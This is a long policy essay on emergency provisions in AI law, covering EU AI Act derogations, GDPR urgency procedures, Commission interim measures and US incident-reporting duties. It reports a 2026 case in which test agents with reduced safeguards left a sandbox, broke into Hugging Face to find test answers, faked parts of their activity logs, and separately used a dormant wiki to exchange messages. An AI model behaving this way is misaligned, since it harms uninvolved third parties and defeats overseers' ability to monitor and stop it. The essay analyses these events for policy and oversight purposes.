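# Emergency provisions in AI law and how they would work in a real AI incident

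## What an emergency provision is and which AI incidents it might face

An emergency provision is a legal clause that lets an authority act faster, or outside the ordinary rules, because of urgent danger. The best-known examples are constitutional. International IDEA's primer *Emergency Powers in Constitutions* notes that most democratic constitutions contain such clauses, under which a government may suspend some rights, concentrate decisions in the executive or even delay elections. The clauses that bear on artificial intelligence are narrower and appear in product-safety law, data protection law, export control and similar statutes. They let a regulator or minister skip a consultation, waive a test, or order a company to withdraw a product before anyone has finished investigating it.

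Many of these clauses predate today's AI, and laws written for AI add few rules about stopping it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. No American AI-specific instrument gives anyone the power to halt a running system. A government facing an AI emergency will therefore probably use whatever related law fits. How well that law fits depends a good deal on where the model is and who holds it.

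### Where the model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term is loose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts helped to produce, defines it as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". The EU AI Act uses a more exact term, "general-purpose AI model", which *Recital 97* and the accompanying definition apply to models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The most powerful of these carry extra duties as models "with systemic risk".

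Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so where the weights are stored matters more to a regulator than almost anything else about the model.

The developer usually keeps a model's weights on servers it controls. Customers send requests through a chat application or an API (an interface that connects their own software to the model) and never hold the model itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with this arrangement: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model. It is close to the best case for an authority trying to stop an incident, because an order to the company can call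 for any of these steps and the company can apply the change to every user at once.

With an open release, by contrast, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and loses all of those controls over each downloaded copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional", since a developer can open a closed model later but nobody can close an open one. Websites that host models can take down their own copies. Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, though a determined one can still find a copy that somebody stored locally or posted elsewhere. They also set out seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. A stop order, meaning any legal order that makes a developer suspend, restrict or withdraw a model, can cut off existing customers only up to the middle of that scale.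 A customer who can fine-tune a model (adjust it with extra training) through an API still depends on the developer's servers, but one who has downloaded the weights does not.

A model may also be deployed internally, meaning that only the company that built it uses it, either before release or without releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced systems will be used this way first. The company can switch off such a model as easily as any other it hosts, but the legal basis for forcing it to do so is weaker. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is blurred, so a system in daily operational use may escape obligations altogether. The European definition leaves room for this because it excludes models that a company uses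 for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer whose engineers rely on an unreleased model every day could argue that it is still a prototype.

### Derogations, urgency procedures and interim measures

Lawyers use several terms for emergency provisions, and they are easy to run together.

A derogation is a permitted, usually temporary, departure from a rule. Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union must ordinarily complete a conformity assessment to show that a system meets the legal requirements. Under the derogation in Article 46 of the EU AI Act, a national market surveillance authority may allow a specific system onto the market before that assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security.

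An urgency procedure lets an authority skip steps such as consultation or a hearing, or postpone them until after the decision. For example, a national data protection authority normally has to coordinate with its counterparts in other countries, but Article 66 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets it act immediately on its own territory in exceptional circumstances. It must then give the other authorities its reasons without delay.

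An interim measure is a temporary order that an authority makes before its investigation reaches a final finding. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides for one covering general-purpose AI models. If there is a risk of serious damage, the European Commission may order a provider to keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding, meaning that the provider appears on first examination to have broken the AI Act.

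These terms overlap. Article 66 is worded as a derogation from the normal procedure and produces "provisional measures", so all of the terms can apply to a single clause. They describe different features of it: which rule gives way, which steps the authority may skip, and how final the result is. A clause can be lenient on one of these and strict on another. Article 46 allows the proof to come later but keeps the standard, since the authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements for high-risk systems.

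### Five parts of a clause

Some legal scholars doubt that emergency powers lend themselves to comparison at all. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* is an attempt to prove them wrong with an index of emergency powers built from six separate scores. A committee of the International Law Association, reviewing how states have handled emergencies over three decades, grouped part of its material under thresholds, declaration and notification, duration, and control. For regulatory clauses a slightly different list is more useful:

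- the trigger, meaning the facts that an authority must find before it may act
- the decision-maker
- the power granted
- the duration
- the review, meaning who can check or undo the decision, and when

The three European examples look like this when set side by side.

| | EU AI Act, Article 46(1) | GDPR, Article 66 | European Commission regulation, Article 5(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Exceptional reasons: public security, life and health, the environment, key industrial and infrastructure assets | Exceptional circumstances and an urgent need to protect people's rights over their data | Urgency from a risk of serious damage, plus a prima facie breach of the AI Act |
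| Decision-maker | National market surveillance authority, on request | National data protection authority | European Commission |
| Power granted | Let a high-risk system onto the market before its assessment is complete | Take provisional measures at home without the usual coordination | Order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market |
| Duration | A limited period while the assessment continues | Three months at most | No limit in the clause |
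| Review | Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object | The European Data Protection Board can decide within two weeks, if an authority asks | None in the clause |

Small differences in the wording of the trigger greatly affect when an authority can act. A data protection authority only has to consider that there is an urgent need to act. The Commission needs both a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach, so a model that is dangerous but breaks no rule would seem to fall outside its power. Perez treats whose evidence counts as a separate element of any power to stop a system. A developer generally knows its own model far better than any authority does, so if the trigger rests on facts that only the developer can supply, the developer has some say in whether an emergency exists.

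Drafters tend to give the bottom two rows less attention. The three-month cap in Article 66 works as a sunset clause, a rule that ends a power or an order on a set date unless someone renews it. Without one, the company has to persuade the authority to lift the measure. A provider can challenge an interim measure in the EU courts, as it can other binding Commission decisions, but that is slower than an automatic expiry. Provisions for restarting are generally weak. None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve during it, or when operation may resume.

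### Loosening and tightening

The provisions in the table also differ in whether they loosen or tighten the rules. Article 46 loosens them so that people can use AI sooner. Its second paragraph goes further than the first, because police or civil protection authorities facing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life may start using a high-risk system without authorisation and request it during or after the use. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. Article 5(3) tightens control so that an authority can stop a model, and other tightening clauses let an authority inspect one.

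An "emergency" clause can either loosen or tighten the rules, so the word is a poor guide to what a government could do about a dangerous model. A statute might contain several emergency clauses and offer no way to pause an AI system. When an authority loosens rules without good cause, people may face decisions from a system that nobody has finished checking. Unjustified tightening takes a working tool away from its users, some of whom may rely on it for their own security.

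Emergency powers that tighten the rules are hard to separate from ordinary ones. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The implementing regulation, which entered into force on August 10 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), allows that access to extend to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. Because the Commission can use these powers without an emergency, it has less need for an emergency provision when one occurs.

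### Three kinds of incident

Whether an emergency provision helps depends on what has gone wrong. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, it was mostly because nobody had clear legal authority to intervene, though someone could have. For physical harms and for systems that act autonomously, it was mostly because the technical capacity was missing. Machine coding of press-style incident reports is imprecise, but the split seems plausible. It matters here because a new legal power can supply authority but not technical capacity.

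The first type of incident is the discovery of a dangerous flaw in a deployed model that its developer hosts and many people use. The flaw might be a way around the model's safeguards or an ability that testing missed. Stopping the model is technically easy, but it is hard to judge how serious the flaw is, whether rival models can already do the same thing, and how much a shutdown would harm users. This makes the trigger and the review the difficult parts of an emergency provision to apply. An incident of this type occurred in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led the company Anthropic to disable two models for all customers, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) recounts.

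A different kind of incident occurs when a model escapes the isolated environment where its developer is testing it and starts acting on other people's systems. This happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (OpenAI, 2026). An authority cannot respond until it learns of the incident, and the victim may notice an intrusion without knowing that an AI system is behind it or whose it is. The model may never have reached the market, so product law may not apply.

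Such an escape is a form of loss of control in the broad sense, in which an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also of Apollo Research, propose three degrees: "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (great damage, containable at a possibly great cost) and a "strict" form that includes human extinction. An intrusion that a victim's own security staff can shut down would probably count as deviation. A clause limited to the narrow meaning would then not apply to it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control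 incident should trigger an emergency response.

The remaining case is a model whose weights many people have already downloaded. A month after release, users might discover that a little extra training removes the safeguards. Even a developer willing to obey a stop order could not shut down the copies other people hold. An authority could turn to hosting sites, firms that rent out computing power, or particular users if it can find them. Tse and colleagues point out that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. This helps the authority a little because it has fewer actors to target, though they are presumably more capable.

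The same situation can arise if a model's weights are stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. They also estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If the gap stays that small, a stop order against a hosted model may help for only months before a model with similar abilities is available to download.

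## Derogations that let AI be used sooner in an emergency

The EU AI Act's main clauses on urgent situations loosen its rules. Article 46 does so for high-risk systems, and part of Article 5 does so for live facial recognition by the police. *Recital 130*, on the AI Act Service Desk, gives the reason for Article 46: "rapid availability of innovative technologies may be crucial" for health, safety and the environment. The drafters were thinking of a state that lacks a tool it needs, and these clauses do little for a state that needs to get rid of one.

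### Article 46 step by step

Under Article 46 of the EU AI Act, the procedure begins with a "duly justified" request to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. The article does not specify who may make the request, though it would presumably be the system's developer or the body that wants to use it. The request must concern a specific high-risk system, so an authority cannot approve a whole class of software.

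Permission applies only within the state that grants it. It is temporary, but the article sets no maximum length. The article requires only that the conformity assessment finish without undue delay, so a provider that already has permission may feel little pressure to hurry.

Police and civil protection authorities may start using an AI system and apply for authorisation afterwards, even when no lives are at risk. Urgency "for exceptional reasons of public security" is enough. They must apply "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline in hours or days. Everyone else, including hospitals and electricity companies, has to wait for the authority's answer.

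The authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states about each authorisation, though it may leave out sensitive operational data about police work. If nobody objects within the 15 days allowed, an ordinary authorisation counts as justified. If another state objects, or the Commission thinks the authorisation breaches EU law, the Commission consults the state concerned, hears the companies involved and decides. The national authority must withdraw an authorisation that the Commission finds unjustified. However, the Commission has no deadline for deciding, and nothing in the article suspends the authorisation in the meantime, so a poor authorisation could easily stay in force after the crisis ends.

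### Facial recognition before a judge has agreed

Article 5 forbids the police to use real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which in practice mostly means software that compares the faces of passers-by with a database as they walk past. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* goes through the three exceptions:

- a targeted search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
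- preventing an imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in a listed offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

A judge or an independent administrative authority normally has to approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, the police may start without approval if it was "effectively and objectively impossible" to get it in time, but they must then request it within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results.

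Even in an urgent case, the police must meet nearly all the other requirements. They must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and the Future of Privacy Forum stresses that they cannot write this assessment afterwards to justify a decision already taken. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The police must also notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. They can use the exceptions, including the urgent route, only in a member state that has passed its own law setting out which exceptions it allows, for which crimes, and who gives the approval.

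Urgent use could still become routine. The Act does not cap the number of urgent uses, and if judges approved every request the next morning, prior approval would in effect become a formality. The terrorism exception covers "foreseeable" threats, which can last for months, but the police would then have had enough time to see a judge first, so a strict reading of the impossibility test should rule out the urgent route. Much depends on how willing judges are to refuse requests, and there is little record to go on. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that data protection authorities had done little about live police use before the Act, and that their biometric cases were aimed at private companies such as Clearview AI.

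Deletion is only a partial remedy, because an officer who has seen a match will remember it. The Commission's guidelines also warn that a "feeling of constant surveillance" could keep people away from demonstrations. Deleting the data the next day does not undo that effect.

Article 46 looks easier to apply more broadly than intended. It has no 24-hour limit, does not require that prior permission was impossible to obtain, and covers a much wider range of police software.

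### What Article 46 has to derogate from today

Article 46 currently seems to be an exception to a duty that does not yet apply to anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to start. Under the EU AI Act's amended *Article 113*, Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for policing or critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

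Article 46 has applied since August 2, 2026, because it is in Section 5, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Article 43, which sets out the assessment procedure, is in the same section and also applies. But the Omnibus did postpone Section 1, which determines which systems are high-risk, Section 2, which contains the requirements they must meet, and Section 3, which obliges providers to have them assessed. There are therefore no requirements in force for an assessment to check.

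A government that wants to use an unassessed system in December 2026 therefore needs no derogation from these rules. It also avoids the safeguards that come with one, so it does not have to inform other states or give them a chance to object, and the refusal of a derogation cannot force it to stop. Other law still applies, including data protection law and the prohibitions in Article 5, which took effect in February 2025.

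A system already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply on their new dates comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, it must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. A state that installs a system in 2027 could therefore run it for years without the assessment that Article 46 only postpones.

The delay may also affect how well the clause works later. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text from May, attributed the delay partly to the late setting up of the national authorities that would have to answer an urgent request.

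### The EU's market emergency rules

In 2024 the European Union also adopted the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, for crises that disrupt supply chains or free movement inside the EU. It covers services as well as goods, and the Council, which represents the member states, could probably list an AI service as "crisis-relevant" if it were indispensable and essential to the response. The law excludes semiconductors, electricity and defence products, so it could not be used to secure AI chips.

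Listing a service does not exempt it from the AI Act. The power to skip product tests comes from two companion laws, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748* and *Directive (EU) 2024/2749*, which amend the rules for products such as machinery, lifts and radio equipment. Neither amends the AI Act, so they don't help stand-alone AI software, though AI built into one of these products may benefit along with the product. For AI in many regulated products, Article 46 likewise allows only the derogations in the product's own law. The Omnibus has now moved AI in machines largely out of the AI Act and into machinery law.

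The EU's emergency procedure for machinery, by comparison, requires the Council to declare an emergency and list the type of machine, and the Commission then to activate the special procedures. A member state may authorise a machine that has not been through the usual independent testing only after these steps. The manufacturer must still demonstrate that the machine meets every essential safety requirement. The authorisation must describe how, and must set an end date no later than the end of the emergency. The machine may not carry the CE mark that normally signals conformity with EU rules.

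These conditions are better than those in Article 46, which doesn't specify what evidence the authority needs or when permission must end. But they require two EU institutions to act first. That may be tolerable in a shortage of protective equipment that lasts for months, but such a procedure would be of little use in a cyberattack.

### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) has a larger effect than any of these derogations and does not require an emergency. It excludes an AI system from the Act to the extent that someone supplies or uses it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service can qualify. It does not need a regulator's approval and does not expire.

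The EU AI Act exempts systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so it still applies if an army lends its system to the police for ordinary crime. The Act covers public security but leaves national security to the member states, and a serious attack on infrastructure could reasonably count as either. A government has to follow Article 46 if it treats the attack as a matter of public security, but owes no explanation under the Act if it treats it as a matter of national security.

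### A power grid under attack

Suppose attackers are using AI agents to break into a country's grid control systems. The grid operator has a defensive AI system available, but its vendor has never put it through a conformity assessment.

Whether an operator needs a derogation depends first on what the system can do. The Act lists "safety components" in the supply of electricity as high-risk, but Recital 55 excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Software that detects intruders and blocks their accounts is therefore probably not high-risk, and the operator can switch it on without a derogation. Software that can open circuit breakers or cut off a district is more likely to be high-risk, because a malfunction could endanger people.

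If the attack happens in December 2026, the operator can use even the second kind of system, for the reasons given above. If it happens in 2028 and the system is new, the request would go to a national authority, because the Commission's AI Office does not have exclusive competence over certain listed high-risk systems, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. The Council of the European Union's text includes critical infrastructure among those systems. Protecting "key industrial and infrastructural assets" is one of the permitted grounds for a derogation, so the request would easily meet that condition.

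The authority must still be satisfied that the system meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider of a grid system ordinarily carries out the assessment itself, so the derogation spares it only its own testing and paperwork, not a long wait for an outside laboratory. But the authority would want to see the results of that testing before deciding. With an attack under way, officials would have to either refuse the derogation or take the provider's word that the system complies.

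A civil protection agency could act faster by putting the system into service itself and applying for authorisation afterwards. That would need planning, because the agency would have to operate software connected to another organisation's grid. If the authority then refused, the agency would have to switch off the system immediately, even if the attackers were still inside the grid. It would also have to discard all of the system's results, perhaps including records of the intrusion that investigators need, and neither step would reverse a blackout that the system had caused.

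Most governments would probably call the attack a matter of national security and let a military or intelligence unit run the system under Article 2(3), which is the quickest route and involves the least review. This becomes awkward if the operator wants to keep the system for everyday protection after the attack and its use is no longer exclusively for national security.

### Whether any of these clauses could stop a model

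None of these derogations would help the government stop the model behind the attack. Use of a system under Article 46 can end if the authority refuses permission, the Commission has that permission withdrawn, or it expires. These measures only undo what the article itself allows, so they can't be used against a model whose developer never needed permission under it. They also apply to only one system in one country, while the general-purpose model inside that system may be running in thousands of other products.

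Article 5 can require a police force to switch off its facial recognition, but the vendor may keep selling the underlying model for lawful uses. Article 2(3) preserves a state's national security powers but does not add to them, so a government that wanted to halt a model on national security grounds would need a power in its own law. The exclusion in Article 2(3) could even make a halt harder, because the Act's enforcers have no authority over a system that a state uses exclusively for defence.

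The market emergency rules are even weaker. The Commission can ask a company to prioritise producing or supplying crisis-relevant goods, but the choice to accept "remains entirely with the economic operator". The EU has to use its ordinary enforcement powers and interim measures to take a model off the market.

Article 46 could also make it harder to restrict a model later. A national authority might approve an emergency system built on a model that the Commission is already investigating, and the article does not require it to check. Once a power grid depends on that system, restricting the model becomes much more disruptive. The Commission receives notice of the authorisation and has 15 days to object, which is probably the best opportunity to notice the conflict, but the system may already be running by then.

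## How authorities learn that an incident has happened

An authority learns that a company wants a derogation when the company applies for one. Nobody applies for a stop order, so the authority has to learn of the danger from the developer, a victim or an outsider. In July 2026, the developer learned of the attack a week after the victim had ended it.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a research model it never meant to release. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability, and it meant to keep them in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. They got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien)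 calls this the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report. Covino and colleagues, writing before that report, put the first escape attempt at about July 9 and OpenAI's first clues at July 18 or 19.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| July 8–9 | Agents leave the sandbox and reach the internet | OpenAI does not notice |
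| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out | Hugging Face knows that an AI agent attacked it, but not whose |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes a notice | The public learns of an attack by an unknown agent |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI sees no link to its own models |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents moving through its own network | OpenAI still sees no link to Hugging Face |
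| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence | Both realise that OpenAI's models were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI publishes its first account | The public learns whose models they were |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its 38-page technical report | The public learns of warning signs going back to May |

The agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server to administrative control over several groups of servers. All the reporting deadlines in the laws below are longer than that.

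OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI's investigators found some login credentials, and when the company asked Hugging Face to cancel them, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Each company held part of the evidence, and there is no sign that any authority could have compared the two parts.

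OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring alert led staff to unexpected activity in a hacking test, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They shut the service down and fixed the flaws they knew of, and the tests resumed two days later.

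These dates matter because a reporting deadline usually runs from the moment a company "discovers" an incident. The outside research groups that investigated, METR and Redwood Research, cannot establish when OpenAI discovered this one. According to Mission Local, they examined only June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and responded.

An official who learned of the incident on July 21 would still have had model use to stop, because OpenAI did not finish shutting down its known work with the research model's family until July 23. It found one more version still running on July 29.

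### What the US government knew

The government first learned of the intrusion from the victim, Hugging Face. The company said in its July 16 notice that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*), but it could not name the attacker. Reuters reported that someone had alerted the FBI well before OpenAI noticed anything, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

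It is less clear when OpenAI itself told federal officials. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but gave no date in that statement. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment.

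On July 23 a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). A later Reuters article, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted, says the briefing was about "OpenAI's disclosure". This suggests that the White House may have learned that the models were OpenAI's at about the same time as the public, though it doesn't rule out an earlier private call.

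Covino and colleagues note that no federal rule requires companies to report on internal models or on incidents involving them. The White House has since drawn up a voluntary framework for the most powerful models, but the final version has no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials who wanted to know more had to ask, as a coalition of fifteen state attorneys general did on August 3, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Members of Congress also demanded records, but "to little avail," according to Mission Local.

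### California's four kinds of reportable incident

Several states do have reporting duties. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

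- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

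Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. The same doubts apply about whether those laws cover the July incident, whatever deadlines they set.

SB 53 does not exempt unreleased models, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use. But the breach may have caused too little harm to qualify. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the clauses on weights and on loss of control. The definition of catastrophic risk fits the agents' conduct well, since it includes both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But it also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and the breach caused nothing close to that.

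That leaves the deception clause, which has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena find each uncertain and conclude that OpenAI arguably did not have to report.

On deception, they considered that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, METR has since found that agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the deception condition considerably easier to meet.

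SB 53's condition about evaluations is also easier to meet than it appears. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion. Their reading seems better than that of KQED's article, which treats SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running.

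The hardest condition is that the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less serious than mass casualties, and that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk in some loose sense. But in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot" and as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". After publishing that statement, OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that the incident demonstrated no material increase in risk.

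California officials nevertheless read the law narrowly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The office later told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. Developers who know how the office reads the law have little reason to report a similar case.

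Even on the broad reading, the report would have been of little use in an emergency. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, its deadline to report was August 4, two weeks after it had told the public. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and the note about internal use. The state may pass it on to the federal government but does not have to.

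Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. These summaries might eventually have mentioned the agents' behaviour in May, but a quarterly summary is too slow to trigger an emergency response.

### The European duty and models that never reach the market

Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations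 that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) discusses this definition for high-risk AI systems but doesn't cover the separate duty for general-purpose models.

The EU's code of practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed in full, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". It allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If the five-day limit applied and began on July 20, OpenAI had until July 25.

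Whether the reporting duty applied depends partly on which model is in question. TNW notes that the duty begins only once a provider places a model on the market, and the research model that did most of the damage was never placed on the market. An American developer could test such a model for months, let it break into a European company, and argue that the duty had never begun.

GPT-5.6 Sol complicates this argument because OpenAI was selling it, and its agents repeated part of the attack and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The Commission could argue that this was an incident involving a marketed model and, if any of the data was personal, perhaps also an infringement of rights. OpenAI could answer that the tested version had reduced safeguards and was not the product it sold. In July the Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for failing to report,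 because its enforcement powers began on August 2.

Informal contact may have worked better than the formal reporting duty. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had told Brussels about incidents "bilaterally before they become public". Anthropic and Meta have also publicised cases in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those cases either, so California had to rely on the companies to disclose them voluntarily.

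Another OpenAI incident shows that a provider's report can come late. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to exchange messages, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5, although Reuters had established that the company's leadership knew weeks before the company said anything. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived, and nobody has explained which obligation it was meant to satisfy.

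### The proposed seven-day federal duty

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, before the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of when they know or "reasonably" believe that a reportable activity has occurred. The Secretary would have to set a shorter deadline where the risk of serious harm is imminent or ongoing. A violation could cost up to $2 million, and each day would count as a separate offence. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a normal deadline of 72 hours.

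Under Moran's bill, developers would have to report a model that tries to evade human oversight, circumvent safeguards or obtain unauthorised access to systems, even if no harm has happened. The bill exempts behaviour that comes "solely" from an evaluation designed to elicit it, provided the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate how it would act in deployment. OpenAI could try to use this exception, since a hacking test is designed to elicit unauthorised access, but the agents attacked a real company instead of the practice target.

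The exception would probably not matter, because it does not apply to the other items on the list. Developers would also have to report capabilities that could materially enable serious cyberattacks, and the July breach demonstrated such capabilities. The bill also covers near misses, where only luck or a third party prevented a serious risk to national security or public safety. The breach might count as one because Hugging Face defended against it, although it is debatable whether it would otherwise have become that serious.

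Counting from July 20, the deadline would have been July 27, again after the public disclosure. A duty like this could have made a difference by requiring reports on the earlier signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet use that apparently occurred during training. The exception for evaluations does not cover training, so a report would have been due in early June. If the June 27 alert had also counted, a report on it would have been due by July 4, a week before the attack on Hugging Face.

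The duty would apply only if Congress had passed the bill long before the incident. It covers only models that the Secretary has designated by regulation, and the Secretary would have 180 days to write those regulations.

The bill would also bar the government from using the information in a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The government could still use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety, so a report could probably support a stop order under another law. These limits make it less risky for a developer to report early, when it isn't yet sure that anything serious has happened.

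A duty this broad might produce more reports than officials can use. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and many such attempts could count as circumventing safeguards. They suggest a short initial notice followed by a fuller account, which would reduce developers' work, but officials would still have to decide which notices were urgent. Even with full access to the systems involved, OpenAI's own staff let the test continue after looking into the June 27 alert.

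## What legally counts as an AI emergency

An official who had seen OpenAI's June 27 alert could have ordered the test to stop only if some law treated what the alert showed as an emergency. Four legal texts define an AI emergency precisely enough to compare. Two are in force in the European Union, and the other two are proposals in the United States and Britain.

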